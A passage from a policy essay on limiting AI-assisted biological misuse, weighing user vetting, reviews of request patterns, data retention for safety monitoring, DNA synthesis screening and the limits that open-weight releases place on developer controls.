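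The evidence that vetting prevents harm is mostly indirect. Vetting works by reducing the share of users who intend harm. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 of whom intend harm, and the checks turn away nine of those 10 along with 20% of the honest applicants. One harmful person remains among about 8,000 users, compared with one in 1,000 before. A reviewer who sees a worrying request from this group can reasonably start by assuming it has an innocent explanation. But the checks also turn away 1,998 honest people.

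Those honest people are unlikely to be a random selection. On the form for its programme, OpenAI asks an organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person in charge of monitoring that risk. Examples of such controls include regular access reviews and dividing sensitive duties between people. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and must compensate OpenAI if third parties bring claims over use that breaks the terms. A large drug company has the staff to meet these requirements, but a start-up with three employees can hardly divide its duties, and a retired virologist who works alone has no organisation to name on the form.

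Foreign laboratories have an additional problem because governments influence who gets access. After the US export order in the summer, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. In September, it said it was coordinating with the government to give access to a wider set of domestic and international partners. A public health institute in Nairobi or Dhaka may have as good a reason to study a virus as one in Boston, and may be closer to the outbreak.

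Biologists have also had to wait. In June, Anthropic said it would soon open a broader trusted access programme for Mythos 5. By September it had enrolled its first life scientists but had not opened enrolment to others. That wait is a noticeable share of a doctoral student's three-year grant.

Developers can reply that if one person in a trusted laboratory misuses a model, colleagues and internal controls may be the only way to find out. This justifies asking for controls, but not making every applicant build them alone. A university could take responsibility for small companies on its campus, and a national academy could vouch for independent scientists. OpenAI has also reduced the loss a little by giving everyone a free add-on that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

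A more basic objection to vetting is that the most dangerous applicants may have excellent credentials, as the researchers in the Soviet programme did. Vetting is therefore better at excluding lone impostors than at excluding state programmes. A developer can partly compensate by checking an institution's connections and funding, and by continuing to monitor it after granting access.

### Looking at patterns

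A series of requests can reveal a project that no single request would, because weak evidence adds up. Nearly everyone who asks for a price, a diagnosis of a failed test or advice on confidentiality has an ordinary reason. Fewer people ask for all three about the same unusual product, and fewer still also describe a customer they want to keep off the paperwork. In the case of the buyer in Moscow, the briefings for the director were unusual, even though the requests for quotes were ordinary.

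The arithmetic shows how much a series can add. If each request is L times as common among people with a harmful project as among everyone else, and the requests are independent pieces of evidence, then after n requests

new odds = starting odds × Lⁿ

Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 100,000 and L is 3. One request raises the odds to 3 to 100,000, which is no reason to do anything. Four raise them to 81 to 100,000, or about 1 to 1,200. Ten raise them to about 59,000 to 100,000, which means a 37% chance that the person has a harmful project. (The numbers are again invented.)

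In practice, requests are rarely independent, because someone who asks one question about a failed pump will probably ask five more. A reviewer who has seen the first question learns little from the rest. A useful pattern combines different kinds of evidence, such as a purchase, a technical problem and a stated customer. If L is 1, as it may be for general troubleshooting questions, no number of requests changes the odds.

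The threat report is the best public evidence that reviewing patterns works. Anthropic traced whole operations, including one by Russian spies who used Claude for work ranging from registering web domains to sorting stolen data. It used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities where it thought that appropriate. These successes don't show how many operations Anthropic missed. Only one of the misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos models, but that isn't very reassuring, because the report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and Fable 5 didn't come out until June.

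Reviewing patterns requires records, so Anthropic by default requires users of Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Many businesses had previously arranged for zero data retention, under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. A hospital may have promised its patients that nobody outside will store their records, and a drug company may fear that a leak would reveal an invention before it has a patent. The 30-day limit is a compromise, since investigators could learn more from a longer record, but a theft would also expose more.

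Almost all the people who lose privacy have done nothing wrong. Some people will also ask fewer questions if they know that somebody might read them later. A journalist protecting a source and a woman planning to leave a violent husband both have reason to worry, and neither can negotiate a special contract.

Anthropic's answer for businesses is a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the prompts and answers on cloud infrastructure it controls. Automated systems monitor them there, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers and compares its privacy to that of zero data retention. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme who already had zero data retention can keep it for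 Mythos 5.2.

This is a good reply for an honest company worried about leaks or a rogue employee, because the company wants to find misuse as much as Anthropic does. It protects less well when the organisation itself is misusing the model, since the human reviewers then work for the people under review and much more depends on the automated part. It also doesn't help individuals, who still have to trust the developer with their conversations. For them, a developer could at least review patterns only in dangerous subjects, so that most people's questions, such as those about failed bread or late deliveries, would not be reviewed.

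### Checking the physical step

Someone who wants to misuse biology eventually has to do physical work, and a model's developer may no longer be involved by then. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. In synthesis screening, the seller compares the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate need. If a sequence matches, a specialist reviews the order and may ask questions before deciding whether to fill it.

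A DNA seller therefore knows what a customer is buying, where it is going and who is paying, while an AI model has only the customer's request. The check also works whichever model the customer used, if any. For these reasons, Righetti and colleagues recommend that governments make screening mandatory. They argue that such physical checkpoints matter more as digital safeguards become easier to get round, because an AI agent that can write code can't get past a physical check so easily. They also recommend oversight of cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers.

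Nobody can count the attacks that screening has prevented. The history of drug precursors gives some indirect evidence that screening works, but it also suggests that screening would become less effective if the lists and software stayed the same while biology changed. Righetti and colleagues want screening to keep pace with AI, and suggest using AI tools to recognise new designs that current systems miss.

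The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union control exports of genetic material from listed pathogens, but at the end of 2025 none of them had a general law requiring every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders and customers.

The United States has relied on conditions attached to research funding. A federal framework published in 2024 told agencies to require their grant holders to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The government's AI Action Plan, published that July, again called for making screening a condition of federal research funding. Such rules cover most American universities but not private buyers without grants. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would require the sellers themselves to screen.

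The British government published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that asks sellers to check both orders and customers, and buyers to choose sellers who do. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make these checks compulsory across the EU. Commission proposals become law only after the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on them, which often takes years.

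Voluntary screening puts careful sellers at a disadvantage, because they pay for software and specialists while careless sellers can charge less and deliver sooner. A law requiring screening would remove that disadvantage within a country. Sellers in countries without such a law could still undercut those who screen, so the three governments would benefit considerably from agreeing on common standards.

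Screening burdens customers too, through higher prices and delays. As with vetting by AI companies, a well-known university will usually pass quickly, while a new company or a foreign laboratory may have to explain itself. The burden seems easier to justify than that of AI vetting, because the check applies to one order instead of to everything a scientist might want to ask. Sellers could reduce it by accepting one another's checks, so a laboratory has to prove its identity only once.

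The main objection, which is correct, is that screening covers only one step in one field. It doesn't prevent fraud or hacking, and it can't stop a person from learning why an experiment failed. These gaps are a reason to find similar checkpoints in other fields, such as banks' checks on unusual payments, and to keep some limits on expert troubleshooting, which involves no seller who could screen the attacker.

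### How long a developer's conditions can last

Limiting detail, vetting users and reviewing patterns all require a developer to control access to its model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release. Anyone with a copy can then alter the model, and no company sees what they ask it.

A developer's conditions therefore help most while its model is ahead of the open-weight ones. That lead may vary by danger, and in hazardous biology it may depend partly on whether open-weight developers filter their training data. Running a very large open-weight model also takes expensive hardware and some skill, which gives a little protection against lone beginners and almost none against states.

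Getting the safeguards right takes time, which uses up part of the lead. Anthropic needed about two months to replace Fable 5's crude biology classifier with a better one, and about three to enrol its first life scientists. If open-weight models catch up quickly, a biologist could spend most of the time that a model is uniquely useful waiting for permission to use it. By the time permission arrived, an attacker might be able to download a model nearly as good.

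When an open-weight model can give the same help as a restricted one, the restriction mostly inconveniences honest customers, and the developer should usually drop it. By then there will be more capable models, and the newest may be able to do something more dangerous that justifies a new restriction.

Governments could try to prolong the lead by restricting the release of the most dangerous open-weight models. That would be hard to enforce abroad, and it would take a useful tool from the small and foreign laboratories that the vetting programmes already serve worst. The checks on physical goods don't depend on the lead. A DNA company can examine an order the same way whether the customer got advice from Mythos, a downloaded model or a colleague.
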